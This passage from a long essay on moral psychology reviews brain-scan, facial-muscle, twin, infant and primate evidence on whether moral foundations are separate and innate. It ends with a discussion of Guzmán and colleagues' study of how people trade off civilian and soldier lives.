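The correlation of 0.71 comes from predicting the ratings of people in the discovery group whose scans the computer had set aside. In new groups the correlation was lower, as usually happens, but still clearly above zero. The values in the last column are higher because the pattern is better at ranking one person's judgments than at comparing people, who may differ in how strongly their brains respond and how they use the rating scale.

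The researchers conclude that the brain computes wrongness with a shared code spread over many regions. They also examined systems specific to care, fairness and purity. They found that the brain's representation of wrongness partly overlaps with its representations of negative feeling and disgust.

This is the best evidence from brain scans for something common to all moral judgment, and monists may well welcome it. But separate responses to cruelty and betrayal could still feed into one sense of how wrong an act is. Similarly, if a house has a smoke detector and a motion sensor wired to the same siren, someone who records only the siren can tell how serious the alarm is, but not how many kinds of detector the house has. It is also a separate question whether people use a shared sense of wrongness to weigh one moral concern against another.

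The studies built on the foundations are also less independent than they appear. *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues, 2026), which Khoudary co-authored, describes a shared set of scans from 152 people in four studies, all of whom judged the same vignettes. The groups of 64 and 27 in the table are the same size as the samples from 2023 and 2022, so they are probably the same people. If so, the evidence for separate patterns and the evidence for a common one come partly from the same people judging the same vignettes. That makes the two findings easy to combine, but any peculiarity of the vignettes will affect both.

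### Watching a film

Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026) used a film rather than written sentences, which are an unusual way to encounter wrongdoing. In *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, they scanned 96 Finnish adults watching *Tears of April*, a 70-minute film set in the Finnish Civil War, without asking them to judge anything. Another 43 people watched the film in eight-second clips and rated how much each clip showed care, harm, loyalty, betrayal and 16 other qualities, including pleasure and displeasure.

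The researchers grouped the qualities that rose and fell together over the course of the film, and found four clusters:

- virtue: care, fairness, loyalty, purity, liberty, moral righteousness, pleasure and calmness
- vice: harm, cheating, betrayal, degradation, oppression, moral injustice, displeasure and arousal
- hierarchy: authority and actions that affect a group
- rebellion: subversion of authority and actions that affect an individual

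They then looked for brain activity associated with each cluster. Vice activated the widest network, including many regions involved in emotion. Hierarchy mostly went with reduced activity. All four clusters activated the temporoparietal junction and nearby areas.

These clusters do not match the five foundations. Care, fairness, loyalty and purity were grouped together, while care and harm, which the theory treats as two ends of one foundation, fell into different clusters. Viewers seem to have mainly noticed whether people were behaving well or badly and, separately, who was in charge.

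But despite the article's title, the four dimensions come from the ratings, not the brain scans. They also describe what happens in one film. In a civil war, soldiers may harm, betray and humiliate the same prisoner in one scene. The ratings for all three will then rise together, so we learn little about whether viewers have one response or three. A film about office life, where people might betray a colleague without violence, could produce different clusters. The separation of authority from the other concerns is more interesting, because Khoudary's team found hints of it with an entirely different method.

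Chen's team also compared their results with responses to 44 general social features of the same film. Regions that responded to more social features also responded to more moral dimensions. The main difference was that regions deep in the brain involved in emotion and motivation responded more consistently to the moral content.

### Disgust and anger in the face

If each foundation has its own emotions, people's faces might show which foundation an act has triggered. The *levator labii* muscle raises the upper lip in disgust, and the *corrugator* draws the brows together in anger. *In Bad Taste* (Chapman, Kim and colleagues, 2009) reported that unpleasant tastes, photographs of contaminants and unfair treatment in an economic game all activated the *levator labii*.

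In *Transgressions and Expressions*, Cannon, Schnall and White (2011) extended this to all five foundations. They attached electrodes to the faces of 39 people in Plymouth, told them the electrodes measured brain activity, and played them 90 statements about good and bad behaviour. Participants spent four seconds thinking about each statement. They learned only afterwards that they would hear the statements again and judge them.

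Purity violations, such as eating where one goes to the toilet, activated the disgust muscle most, followed by fairness violations, such as cheating at cards. Harm violations, such as pinching a baby's nose until it cried, activated the frowning muscle. Violations of authority and loyalty did not significantly activate either muscle. The more an impure or unfair act activated the disgust muscle, the more severely people later judged it, and the same was true of harmful acts and the frowning muscle.

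These results are hard to explain if people respond to all wrongs with a single feeling of disapproval. But the results do not match the list of foundations either. Fairness violations produced the same facial expression as purity violations, although Graham and his colleagues associate cheating with anger. A classification based only on facial expressions might group fairness with purity and put harm in a separate category, which would split the individualizing foundations.

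Eight years later, Franchin, Geipel and colleagues (2019), in *Many moral buttons or just one?*, filmed the faces of 33 Italians as they listened to 20 statements about harm and purity. Half were standard examples from research on the foundations. The rest were everyday examples from Gray and Keeney, in which the harmful and impure acts were equally weird. Harm produced anger more often than purity did, as before. But purity violations produced disgust less often than smiles or anger in both sets of statements.

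Franchin and colleagues consider this a problem for moral foundations theory and support for harm-based monism. They add that the link between purity and smiling could still be a sign of separate modules. But smiling would be odd evidence for a foundation that is supposed to make people condemn impurity. A simpler explanation is that people find some of these acts funny, as Cannon and his colleagues had already suggested about their own most extreme examples.

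Other evidence connects disgust with morality more generally. In *Disgust, but not anger provocation, enhances levator labii superioris activity* (2014), inducing disgust increased people's bodily responses to moral themes, but inducing anger did not. In a 2015 review, Cameron, Lindquist and Gray argued that general processes are important in emotion and moral judgment. According to Franchin's team, most studies in the review had found no exclusive link between an emotion and a type of moral content, and the 25 that did had not ruled out other explanations, such as how severe or typical the acts were.

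### From a region to a mental process

Researchers who find activity in the insula while people read a story about impurity often infer that the readers felt disgust. Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is reliable only if that process is the main thing that activates the region. Suppose, for illustration, that the insula is active in 80% of cases where people feel disgust and 40% of cases where they do not, and that a story has a 20% chance of disgusting its reader. Out of 100 readers, 16 will feel disgust and have an active insula, while 32 will have an active insula without feeling disgust. An active insula therefore raises the chance that a reader felt disgust from 20% to only 33%.

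The insula also becomes active when people see others in pain, as Lewis and colleagues point out. Activity there during a story about incest could therefore come from disgust at the act or from concern for a victim, and pluralists and monists disagree about which it is.

Activity in the brain regions that people use to think about minds is similarly hard to interpret. The template in Gray's theory contains two minds, so he can claim the shared network in Hopp's study as support. But a pluralist would also expect that network to be active, because readers need to think about minds to follow almost any story about deliberate wrongdoing.

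Greene and Young (2020) suggest that morality has few or no neural mechanisms of its own. They compare it to the category of vehicles, some of which have pedals, some sails and some nuclear reactors. Vehicles are grouped by what they do, and the same may be true of the mental abilities that help people cooperate. This fits the scans well, since all the regions in these studies also take part in other activities. If Greene and Young are right, counting distinctively moral systems in the brain is the wrong way to choose between one foundation and five.

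### What could count against the foundations

Graham and his colleagues wrote in 2013 that foundations are not "spots in the brain" and have no single physiological signature. They offered the theory as an account of how the mind works, which could be true however the brain does this. Khoudary's team accepts this and says that even finding no modules at all in the brain would not have been evidence against modules in the mind.

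Moral foundations could be separate without producing separate patterns in brain scans. A computer can run a spreadsheet and a word processor on the same chip, and someone who measured only the chip's heat might never discover that they are separate programs. But if a failure to find separate patterns can't count against moral foundations theory, finding them can support it only a little. Monists have also rarely said what result they would accept as refuting their view.

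One useful experiment would train a classifier on one set of stories and test it on stories with different subjects. For loyalty, the training stories might be about people who betray a country or a sports team, and the test stories about people who betray a friend. If the classifier recognized betrayal in new stories about countries and teams but not in stories about friends, it probably learned to detect the subject rather than the moral concern. Researchers could also train a classifier on events in which nobody does anything wrong, such as an accidental injury and a plate of rotten food. If it then distinguished cruelty from impurity as well as a classifier trained on moral violations, there would be little reason to think the patterns were related to moral judgment.

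Even the best classifier only finds brain activity that accompanies a judgment, while evidence from brain damage could show which systems the judgment depends on. If one kind of injury left patients indifferent to impurity but as troubled as ever by cruelty, and another kind did the opposite, the two concerns would have to depend on at least partly separate systems. If every injury that weakened one concern weakened the other equally, pluralists could still say that the foundations are separate in the mind, but they could no longer expect evidence from the brain to support that claim.

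## Twins, infants and other animals: evidence that moral concerns are innate

Brain scans of adults reveal little about what people are born ready to learn, because adults have had decades to learn which acts others condemn. To find that out, researchers have compared identical twins with fraternal ones, tested babies, and studied monkeys and apes.

### How twin studies divide up differences

Identical twins have the same genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people, and twins of both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, genes probably explain part of the variation. Researchers divide the variation into three parts: *A*, due to genes; *C*, due to the environment the twins share, such as their parents and neighbourhood; and *E*, due to whatever else makes twins from one home differ.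 Identical twins' scores should then correlate at *A* + *C*, and fraternal twins' scores at *A*/2 + *C*.

Suppose care scores correlate at 0.50 between identical twins and 0.30 between fraternal twins. The gap of 0.20 is half of *A*, so:

- *A* = 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40
- *C* = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10
- *E* = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50

Genes would account for 40% of the variation, a figure called the heritability. *The p factor*, a twin study of children's mental health problems, points out that *E* includes measurement error as well as individual experience. If half the variation in a questionnaire's scores is measurement error, both correlations fall by half, from 0.5 to 0.25 and from 0.3 to 0.15. The estimated heritability then drops to 20%, even though the twins are the same.

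Twin studies also assume that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their morals. If that assumption is wrong, the studies overestimate heritability. They can also underestimate it, because couples often share a religion and a political outlook. Their fraternal twins may then share more than half of the relevant genes, which makes upbringing look more important than it is.

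### Why heritability is not innateness

Moral foundations theory is mainly about a readiness that everyone has, while heritability is about differences between people. Human genes give almost everybody ten fingers, and many people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers could have a low heritability even though genes build hands. Wearing glasses is heritable because short-sightedness runs in families, but people did not evolve to wear them. The heritability of care, whether low or high, would therefore not show whether care is a foundation or something people learn from scratch.

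We should expect almost any trait to be partly heritable. Stewart-Williams, in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, describes a meta-analysis of 2,748 publications and more than 14 million twin pairs in which every trait was partly heritable. According to *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, genes typically account for 30 to 60% of the variation in psychological traits, and shared environments for less than 15%. A heritability of 40% for purity would be within the typical range for psychological traits.

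Twin studies are more useful for testing whether the same genes influence different concerns. Researchers can correlate one twin's care score with the other twin's fairness score. Suppose this correlation is 0.30 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives 0.30 as the genetic contribution to the correlation between care and fairness. If each concern has a heritability of 0.40, the correlation between their genetic influences is 0.30/√(0.40 × 0.40), or 0.75. Most of the genetic influence would then be common to both concerns, but some would be specific to one of them. A figure well below 1 would support pluralism.

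### The dispute over the Australian twins

In 2017, Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and three colleagues reported that Australian twins' foundation scores were unstable and that there was little evidence they were heritable. They inferred that people have no innate moral values, or at least that the MFQ fails to capture them. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology*, Smith went further and suggested that moral intuitions come from people's social environment and experiences, not from evolution. That conclusion would not follow even from perfect measurements, because heritability measures how much of the variation among people is due to genetic differences. An evolved trait, such as having five fingers on each hand, can have low heritability because people differ little in the genes for it.

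In *Are moral foundations heritable?* (2016), Haidt detailed the flaws in the first survey. It had only two questions per foundation, all of them about moral relevance, and his team had dropped three of the ten from the standard questionnaire because they worked badly. To estimate how much these flaws mattered, he took the answers of 28,596 people who had completed an early 40-question version of that questionnaire in 2008 and scored them in three ways.

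| Questions per foundation | Average reliability (consistency of answers) | Average strength of correlation with ideology |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the MFQ) | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 4 (the 20-question version) | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 2 (the first twin survey) | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The second survey, about two years later, used the 20-question version. With reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.71, the two sets of scores would be expected to correlate at no more than about √(0.53 × 0.71), or 0.61, even if nobody's morals had changed. Haidt compared inferring moral change from such scores to having his eight-year-old son draw a mountain twice, two years apart, and concluding from the drawings that the mountain had moved.

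Smith's team had defended the short measure by showing, in other data, that scores from two questions correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with scores from four. But the four questions included the two. Haidt generated four columns of random digits and found that the average of two columns correlated at 0.744 with the average of all four.

His objection is very strong against the claim about stability, which needs two good measurements. It is weaker against the claim about heritability, because that claim needs only one and his own team had endorsed the 20-question version for researchers who could not use a longer one. Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, reanalysed the answers and tried to push heritability up by ignoring the five-factor structure and sex differences, and by removing questions on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. Genes still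 accounted for at most 12 to 14% of the variation on the ten questions and 23 to 24% on the twenty, and models without any genetic influence fitted just as well.

The heritability estimate rose when the questionnaire improved, as Haidt would have predicted, but it stayed below the usual range for psychological traits. Models without genetic effects fit the data equally well, which could mean that genes have no influence or that the sample was too small to detect a modest one.

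Smith and Hatemi also asked twins about moral dilemmas of the kind used to test dual-process theory, which holds that quick emotional reactions compete with slower reasoning about consequences. In a typical dilemma, someone must decide whether to kill one person to save several. This time they found consistent evidence of heritability, so the earlier result seems to have depended partly on the questionnaire. But because such dilemmas mostly set harm to one person against harm to others, they cannot show whether loyalty or purity has a genetic basis of its own.

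### Whether each foundation has its own genetic influences

Smith had said he would be very interested in any study that found the foundations highly heritable, and in how its methods differed from his. Zakharin and Bates (2022) came close to providing one. They combined two independent twin studies with 2,020 participants and used a common pathway model. *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients* explains that this kind of model assumes genes and environments act on an underlying factor, which in turn affects people's scores. Because the factor is whatever several scores have in common, it contains less measurement error than any one of them. Its heritability therefore tends to be higher than that of a raw score and is not directly comparable with Smith and Hatemi's figures.

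The individualizing factor was 49% heritable and the binding factor 66%. The model also needed a general factor of moral concern, which was 40% heritable. The evidence that each foundation is genetically distinct was much patchier. In their abstract, Zakharin and Bates report genetic influences specific to care, fairness and purity, but none specific to loyalty or authority. In the discussion, however, they write that three of the five specific influences were not significant, which would leave only two foundations with their own. Either way, they did not show that loyalty and authority differ genetically. They suggest that people may learn the difference between these two, but think it equally plausible that their shortened questionnaires could not detect it.

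The general factor might be evidence of a single moral sense, as monists could argue, or it could reflect a heritable habit of giving high ratings. *Modular Morals: The Genetic Architecture of Morality as Cooperation*, a 2024 preprint that shares its main title with the grey-matter study, tested Curry's seven kinds of cooperation on a large twin sample. Several heritable factors influenced people's moral values, and models with fewer than seven factors fitted poorly. The model again needed a general factor, but the factor's heritability was not significant, and the researchers thought it might reflect response bias.

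German twins gave a different picture of the binding foundations. Here are the estimates from 102 identical and 171 fraternal pairs, with figures in brackets for what the other two parts leave over:

| Foundation | Genes | Shared environment | Unshared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 76% | (3%) | 21% |
| Fairness | 44% | (6%) | 50% |
| Loyalty | (12%) | 26% | 62% |
| Authority | (0%) | 33% | 67% |
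| Purity | 22% | 33% | 45% |

In these families, genes seem to matter most for care and fairness, while upbringing matters more for the binding foundations. One factor accounted for most of the genetic influence on care, fairness and loyalty, and another accounted for most of the shared environment's influence on loyalty, authority and purity. This would fit the view that children inherit a tendency to care about individuals and learn at home how much to care about the group, but that view is hard to reconcile with a heritability of 66% for the binding factor.

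But the sample is small for such fine comparisons. With this many pairs, a heritability of 40% estimated by the simple method described above has a margin of error of roughly 40 percentage points either way. Chance could therefore explain much of the difference between fairness and loyalty, and perhaps some of the disagreement with Zakharin and Bates.

Genetically separate moral traits do not match the list of foundations very closely. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, describes research by Timothy Bates on 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Bates measured two sides of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Wanting to help everyone impartially was 58% heritable, and willingness to harm some people for a greater good was 42% heritable. The two were largely independent genetically,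 although both concern people's welfare. If each independent genetic influence counted as a foundation, care would have to be split. The title of the justice sensitivity study describes a similar division within fairness, between motives to be principled and motives to be opportunistic.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sex, Drugs, and Genes*, moral views of recreational drugs and openness to casual sex are each about 50% heritable and share much of their genetic basis. A pluralist could say that the same genes make people sensitive to purity in both areas. But Graham and colleagues mention a rival explanation from Robert Kurzban and his co-authors, who think opposition to drugs comes largely from people's views on sex. People who have staked a lot on a committed relationship may dislike drugs because they associate drugs with promiscuity. The shared genes might then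 affect how people approach relationships, without any separate concern for purity.

### Helpers and hinderers

Babies have had less time than adults to learn a culture's morals. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. In some scenes another shape pushed it up from behind, and in others a third shape pushed it down. An experimenter then let the infant choose between the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If the infants had chosen at random, at least 26 of the 28 would have reached for the helper about once in 660,000 attempts.

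To check whether the infants simply liked things that push upwards, the researchers replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and did not move by itself, and the preference disappeared. In 2012 Damian Scarf and his colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced at the top after it received help. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, infants preferred the hinderer. Hamlin answered that the eyes of Scarf's climber did not stay fixed on the summit, so infants may not have understood what it was trying to do.

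Other laboratories got mixed results, and a consortium called ManyBabies organized a much larger test. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, of whom 567 provided usable data. In the social version, 49.34% chose the helper, and in the version with a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

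This is far better evidence than the original experiment provided. Several hundred infants saw the social version, so the margin of error is only about five or six percentage points, and a preference nearly as strong as the one in 2007 is very unlikely for this procedure. Infants may still evaluate others in ways that the hill scenes don't reveal. In 2025 Alessandra Geraci, Hamlin and their colleagues reported that newborns only a few days old looked longer at simple scenes of helping than of hindering. But infants may look longer at a scene because it interests them, surprises them or is easier to follow, so this result is weak evidence that they approve of helping.

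Older children give clearer evidence of care. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult drop things in front of 18-month-olds and try unsuccessfully to reach them. Most of the children handed something back at least once, without praise or reward. Children that age have seen adults help many times, so the experiment is better evidence that a readiness to help appears early than that it is unlearned.

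### Fair shares and familiar voices

The infant research on fairness relies mostly on looking times. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect, so researchers show them an equal and an unequal division and time how long they watch each. In 2017 Talee Ziv and Jessica Sommerville tested 150 infants aged 6 to 15 months. Between 6 and 12 months, infants began to look longer at a three-to-one split of four items between two people than at an even split. Among the older infants, those with siblings reacted differently from those without. An expectation that appears in the first year and varies with life at home could come from an innate readiness that experience develops, as Haidt and his colleagues propose, or from watching how people at home divide things.

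Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack found in 2012 that 19-month-olds expected an experimenter to share toys equally between two toy giraffes that moved and talked, but not between two lifeless ones. They then tested 21-month-olds with a story about tidying up. The children expected both helpers to get a reward if both had worked, but looked longer when both got a reward after one had worked while the other played.

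These children seem to have expected equality in one case and proportionality in the other. Graham and his colleagues now count these as two foundations, but the experiments fit Baumard's single sense of fairness just as well, because nobody in the giraffe scene had earned more than anyone else. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to find a case where infants expect equal shares despite unequal work.

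Infants also notice who belongs with whom. In 2007 Katherine Kinzler, Emmanuel Dupoux and Elizabeth Spelke reported that infants of five or six months preferred to look at someone who had spoken their own language in a native accent, and that ten-month-olds more often accepted a toy from such a person. This is a liking for the familiar, and loyalty requires more. A baby could prefer French speakers without thinking that a French speaker who helps foreigners has done anything wrong.

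Experiments on what infants expect *other* people to do for their groups come closer. Bian, Sloane and Baillargeon (2018) showed children aged one and a half to two and a half a puppet that handed out items to puppets from its own group and another. The children expected equal treatment when there were as many items as puppets, but expected the distributor to favour its own group when there were fewer. Toddlers therefore seem to expect both fairness and group support, and to expect fairness to give way when resources run short. A pluralist can reasonably take this as a sign of two concerns. However, the children may only have been predicting what the puppets would do, much as an adult can expect a politician to favour relatives without thinking it right.

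### Monkeys and apes

Other primates provide the best evidence that care is older than human culture. In 1964 Jules Masserman and his colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food, then set up one chain so that it also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most came to avoid that chain, and one went 12 days without pulling either. Chimpanzees put an arm around the loser of a fight, and in Warneken and Tomasello's tests they sometimes fetched things a person could not reach. None of this requires the animal to judge that anyone has acted wrongly. The monkeys may have found another monkey's distress unpleasant and acted to stop it.

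In 2018, Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare tested whether bonobos prefer helpers, using scenes much like those on the hill. Adult bonobos preferred the hinderer. Krupenye and Hare suggested that bonobos see an animal that can thwart others as powerful and want it as an ally. If so, a scene that psychologists had expected to set off a response to kindness in humans can set off a response to rank in bonobos.

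The animal evidence for a concern with fairness has been challenged the most. In a famous 2003 experiment, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal let capuchin monkeys trade tokens for slices of cucumber. Monkeys that saw a partner get a grape, which they liked much better, often refused to trade or rejected the cucumber. Other researchers suspected that seeing a grape makes a monkey hope for it and reject cucumber, whether or not a partner gets the grape. Several teams that tested capuchins or chimpanzees found that the partner's reward had no effect. In 2024 Oded Ritov and his colleagues combined data from 23 similar studies, covering 18 species, and found no evidence that animals object to getting less than others.

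Even a successful replication would have shown only that an animal objects to being treated unfairly itself. Graham and his colleagues' first criterion for a foundation is concern about acts that do not affect oneself. In 2012, Katrin Riedl and her co-authors tested chimpanzees for this concern by letting them punish thieves. Dominant chimpanzees retaliated against those that stole food from them, but not against those that stole from others. On this evidence, human fairness may have evolved after our ancestors separated from the other apes. That would not make it less innate in humans, but it means the case for its innateness depends more heavily on evidence from infants.

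### The gaps in the 2013 table

In their 2013 table of the evidence for each foundation, Graham and colleagues listed no evidence of innate preparedness for authority in infants, or for purity in infants or other primates. For care, they could then cite the hill experiment, but they would now have to treat it much more cautiously.

Studies of infants have partly filled the gap in the evidence for authority. In 2011 Lotte Thomsen and her colleagues showed that infants understand dominance: those of about ten months and older were surprised when a large block gave way to a small one. But expecting the bigger party to win is not a moral judgment. In 2018 Francesco Margoni, Baillargeon and Luca Surian asked whether infants distinguish respect from fear. Their 21-month-olds watched characters obey either a leader they had treated with respect or a bully who had hit them. The children expected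 the characters to keep obeying the leader after the leader left, but not to keep obeying the bully after the bully left. A year later Maayan Stavans and Baillargeon reported that 17-month-olds expected a leader to step in when one follower took another's share.

These results suggest that toddlers see authority as a relationship with duties on both sides, which is close to what the theory requires. The samples were small, so a replication on the scale of ManyBabies would be useful. Children of this age have also lived with parents who give orders and settle quarrels, so they may have learned what to expect from authority. The experiment with the leader who steps in also allows a monist reading, because the children expected the leader to protect a fair division.

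Researchers have made less progress on purity. Chimpanzees, bonobos and Japanese macaques are reluctant to eat food that has touched faeces or realistic imitations of them, so other primates have something like the disgust that Haidt and Joseph took as the starting point for purity. Human infants show surprisingly little of it. In an experiment Paul Rozin and his colleagues published in 1986, most children under two were willing to eat a mixture of peanut butter and strong cheese that an adult told them was dog faeces. A concern that appears so late could still be innate, as puberty is, but by then children have been taught about dirt for years.

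Comparisons between countries have not supplied the missing evidence either. Graham and colleagues cite research by Florian van Leeuwen and others in which people from countries with a history of more infectious disease scored higher on purity, even after the researchers allowed for national wealth. They also scored higher on loyalty and authority. The finding fits the idea that purity began as a defence against disease, but it gives no reason to think that purity is separate from the other binding foundations. Disease could also have made certain habits useful, which people then passed on through culture rather than genes.

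Mandrills, large monkeys from central Africa, show perhaps the closest thing to a concern for purity in another primate. In 2017, Clémence Poirotte and her colleagues reported that mandrills groomed group members less while they had intestinal parasites, and more again after treatment. The mandrills were responding to the state of another animal's body, as people do when they shun someone they consider unclean. But a mandrill that keeps its distance protects itself from infection, and nobody has yet seen a mandrill object when two others groom each other.

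## Choices between conflicting values: whether people weigh them on one scale

People who care about both loyalty and fairness sometimes have to choose between them, as when a police officer asks them about a friend who has stolen a phone. Research on infants and apes may help explain where the two concerns come from, but not how an adult chooses between them. Psychologists have proposed several answers, and each implies a different pattern of choices across many similar conflicts with different amounts at stake.

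### Three ways to settle a conflict

In a hypothetical dilemma, a country can end a war in four ways. It can save 3 million civilians and no soldiers, 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers, 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers, or no civilians and 6 million soldiers. Each additional civilian death saves two soldiers.

Someone might choose by fixed priority. If civilians come first, the number of soldiers matters only when two options spare equally many civilians. With *c* for civilians spared and *s* for soldiers saved, the rule is:

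(*c*₁, *s*₁) is better than (*c*₂, *s*₂) if *c*₁ > *c*₂, or if *c*₁ = *c*₂ and *s*₁ > *s*₂

This person picks (3, 0), and would still pick it if each civilian death saved a thousand soldiers. Economists call such an order lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

Someone else might weigh the two kinds of lives on a common scale. In the simplest version, the rightness of an option, *v*, is a weighted sum:

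*v* = *αc* + (1 − *α*)*s*

The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, is how much civilian lives count. If it is 0.61, the four options score 1.83, 2.00, 2.17 and 2.34, so the person picks (0, 6). If it is 0.80, they score 2.4, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, so the person picks (3, 0). The highest score is almost always at one end or the other, because every life of the same kind adds the same amount. So people who refuse to compromise may still be weighing civilian lives against soldiers' lives. If they are, those who choose to save civilians would switch to saving soldiers if each civilian death saved enough of them.

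A person might also have competing moral commands that they can't trade off against each other. For example, one might forbid killing civilians while another requires saving as many lives as possible. The person would obey whichever command was stronger at the time, so their answers would jump between extremes, with no compromises.

### Greene's dual-process model

The psychologist Joshua Greene based his theory of competing commands, the best known of its kind, on two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In one, a bystander can switch the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people accept the first and reject the second.

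According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, Greene's model holds that emotional intuitions mostly drive deontological judgments, which appeal to rights and duties. In this model, controlled reasoning supports judgments aimed at the greater good, which psychologists often call utilitarian. *On the Wrong Track* points out that evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the other. For example, intuition could produce both the refusal to push the man and the wish to save the five.

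In 2012 Greene and Fiery Cushman proposed an explanation for why such dilemmas feel impossible to resolve. They suggested that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off an emotional alarm, which the mind treats as an absolute demand that it cannot weigh against anything else. In most other conflicts, such as between saving money and eating well, people can trade one preference off against the other. Cushman and Greene called the idea speculative and asked for an experiment to test it.

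The trolley dilemmas cannot provide one, because nobody can half push a man off a bridge.

### A dilemma that allows compromise

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, designed a dilemma with intermediate answers. They think natural selection gave people a "moral trade-off system" for such cases. In their example, a forager has caught too few fish to feed his children and his sick brother, and his neighbour has refused to give him as much as he asked for. He feels it would be wrong to steal from her and wrong to neglect his brother. He might conclude that he should take three of her ten fish. The right number could change if his brother were close to death, or if he had helped the neighbour generously the week before.

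The proposed system has three parts. The first assigns weights to the conflicting values and builds a "rightness function", which gives every conceivable solution a level of rightness. The second works out which solutions are available, and the third picks the available solution with the highest level. All this happens unconsciously, and the person is aware only that one solution feels most right. The mind builds the function for one situation and then discards it.

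To test the theory, the researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Participants read about a war that country A is certain to win against country B. A can fight B's army, which will kill many soldiers on both sides, bomb B's civilians, which will make B surrender sooner, or do some of each. Participants chose the combination of deaths that they *felt* was morally right, even if it differed from what they thought was right.

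Each participant answered 21 scenarios. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen scenarios offered at least one compromise, and the other six offered only the two extremes.

Every participant answered the scenarios under two framings. In the basic one, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were draftees. In the second, 845 participants read that the civilians had supported the war, while the remaining 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered. If people weigh lives, these details should change the weights.

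### What counts as a consistent set of choices

Confused or careless participants would also pick options from the middle of the list, so compromises alone do not show that people weigh anything. Guzmán and colleagues therefore used revealed preference, a method from economics that infers how people rank options from what they choose. They checked the rankings against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which requires that if someone's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that *x* is at least as right as *y*, no other choice reveals that *y* is more right than *x*.

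Two of the actual scenarios show how a violation can arise. A participant might pick (0, 6) in the scenario with the four options listed above, and (1, 3) in another scenario, where each civilian death saves 3.5 soldiers and the options are (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 7).

- Her first choice implies that (0, 6) is at least as right as (1, 4), which she could have had. And (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), because it saves a million more soldiers and spares just as many civilians. So (0, 6) is more right than (1, 3).
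- Her second choice implies that (1, 3) is at least as right as (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6). So (1, 3) is more right than (0, 6).

She was willing to sacrifice every civilian when each death saved two soldiers, but not when each one saved more than two. These choices contradict each other because no single set of weights could lead her to make both.

Contradictions can also involve three or more scenarios. The number of violations then grows quickly, because the researchers count every contradictory pair. In the appendix, Guzmán and colleagues work through a chain of five solutions that produces 15 violations. Over all 21 scenarios, a participant could make up to 152 violations.

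The method assumes that saving more soldiers or more civilians is always better, and that each extra soldier saved is worth no more civilian lives than the one before. Without some such assumption, one could explain any set of answers by saying that the person thought all the options equally right.

### Consistent compromises

Seventy-one percent of participants compromised at least once. These compromises were mostly not careless mistakes, because in each framing 85% of those who compromised did so at least three times. When a compromise was available, they chose it 58% of the time.

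Depending on the framing, 71% to 78% of all participants never violated the axiom. The table shows results for the basic framing and for several kinds of simulated participant.

| | Never violated the axiom | Seven or fewer violations | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Those who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Those who switched between extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
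| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: average response to the numbers, plus chance | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The figure for all participants slightly overstates how consistent people are, because anyone who always gives the same extreme answer passes automatically. A person who puts civilians first every time is perfectly consistent but isn't weighing one value against another. The row for participants who compromised therefore matters most. Of these participants, 59% made no violations, and as a group they did better than simulated people who were perfectly consistent apart from a single slip.

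Answers also changed sensibly with the framing. Participants sacrificed more civilians when the civilians had supported the war, and fewer when the soldiers had volunteered. Individually, 69% of participants never spared more members of a group when the group was willing than when it was unwilling. Among simulated participants who responded to the numbers but otherwise answered at random, fewer than 1% were as coherent.

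### The fitted rightness function

Guzmán and colleagues then looked for a formula that would reproduce the average answers, and this one fitted closely:

*v* = *α*^(1/*σ*) × *c*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*σ*) × *s*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)

As before, *α* is the weight on civilians. The other parameter, *σ*, is the elasticity of substitution. The higher it is, the more strongly choices respond to the number of soldiers that each civilian death saves. The estimates were 1.88, 1.98 and 1.99 in the three framings. If we set it to 2, every exponent becomes one half, and the formula is easy to work by hand:

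*v* = √(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*)

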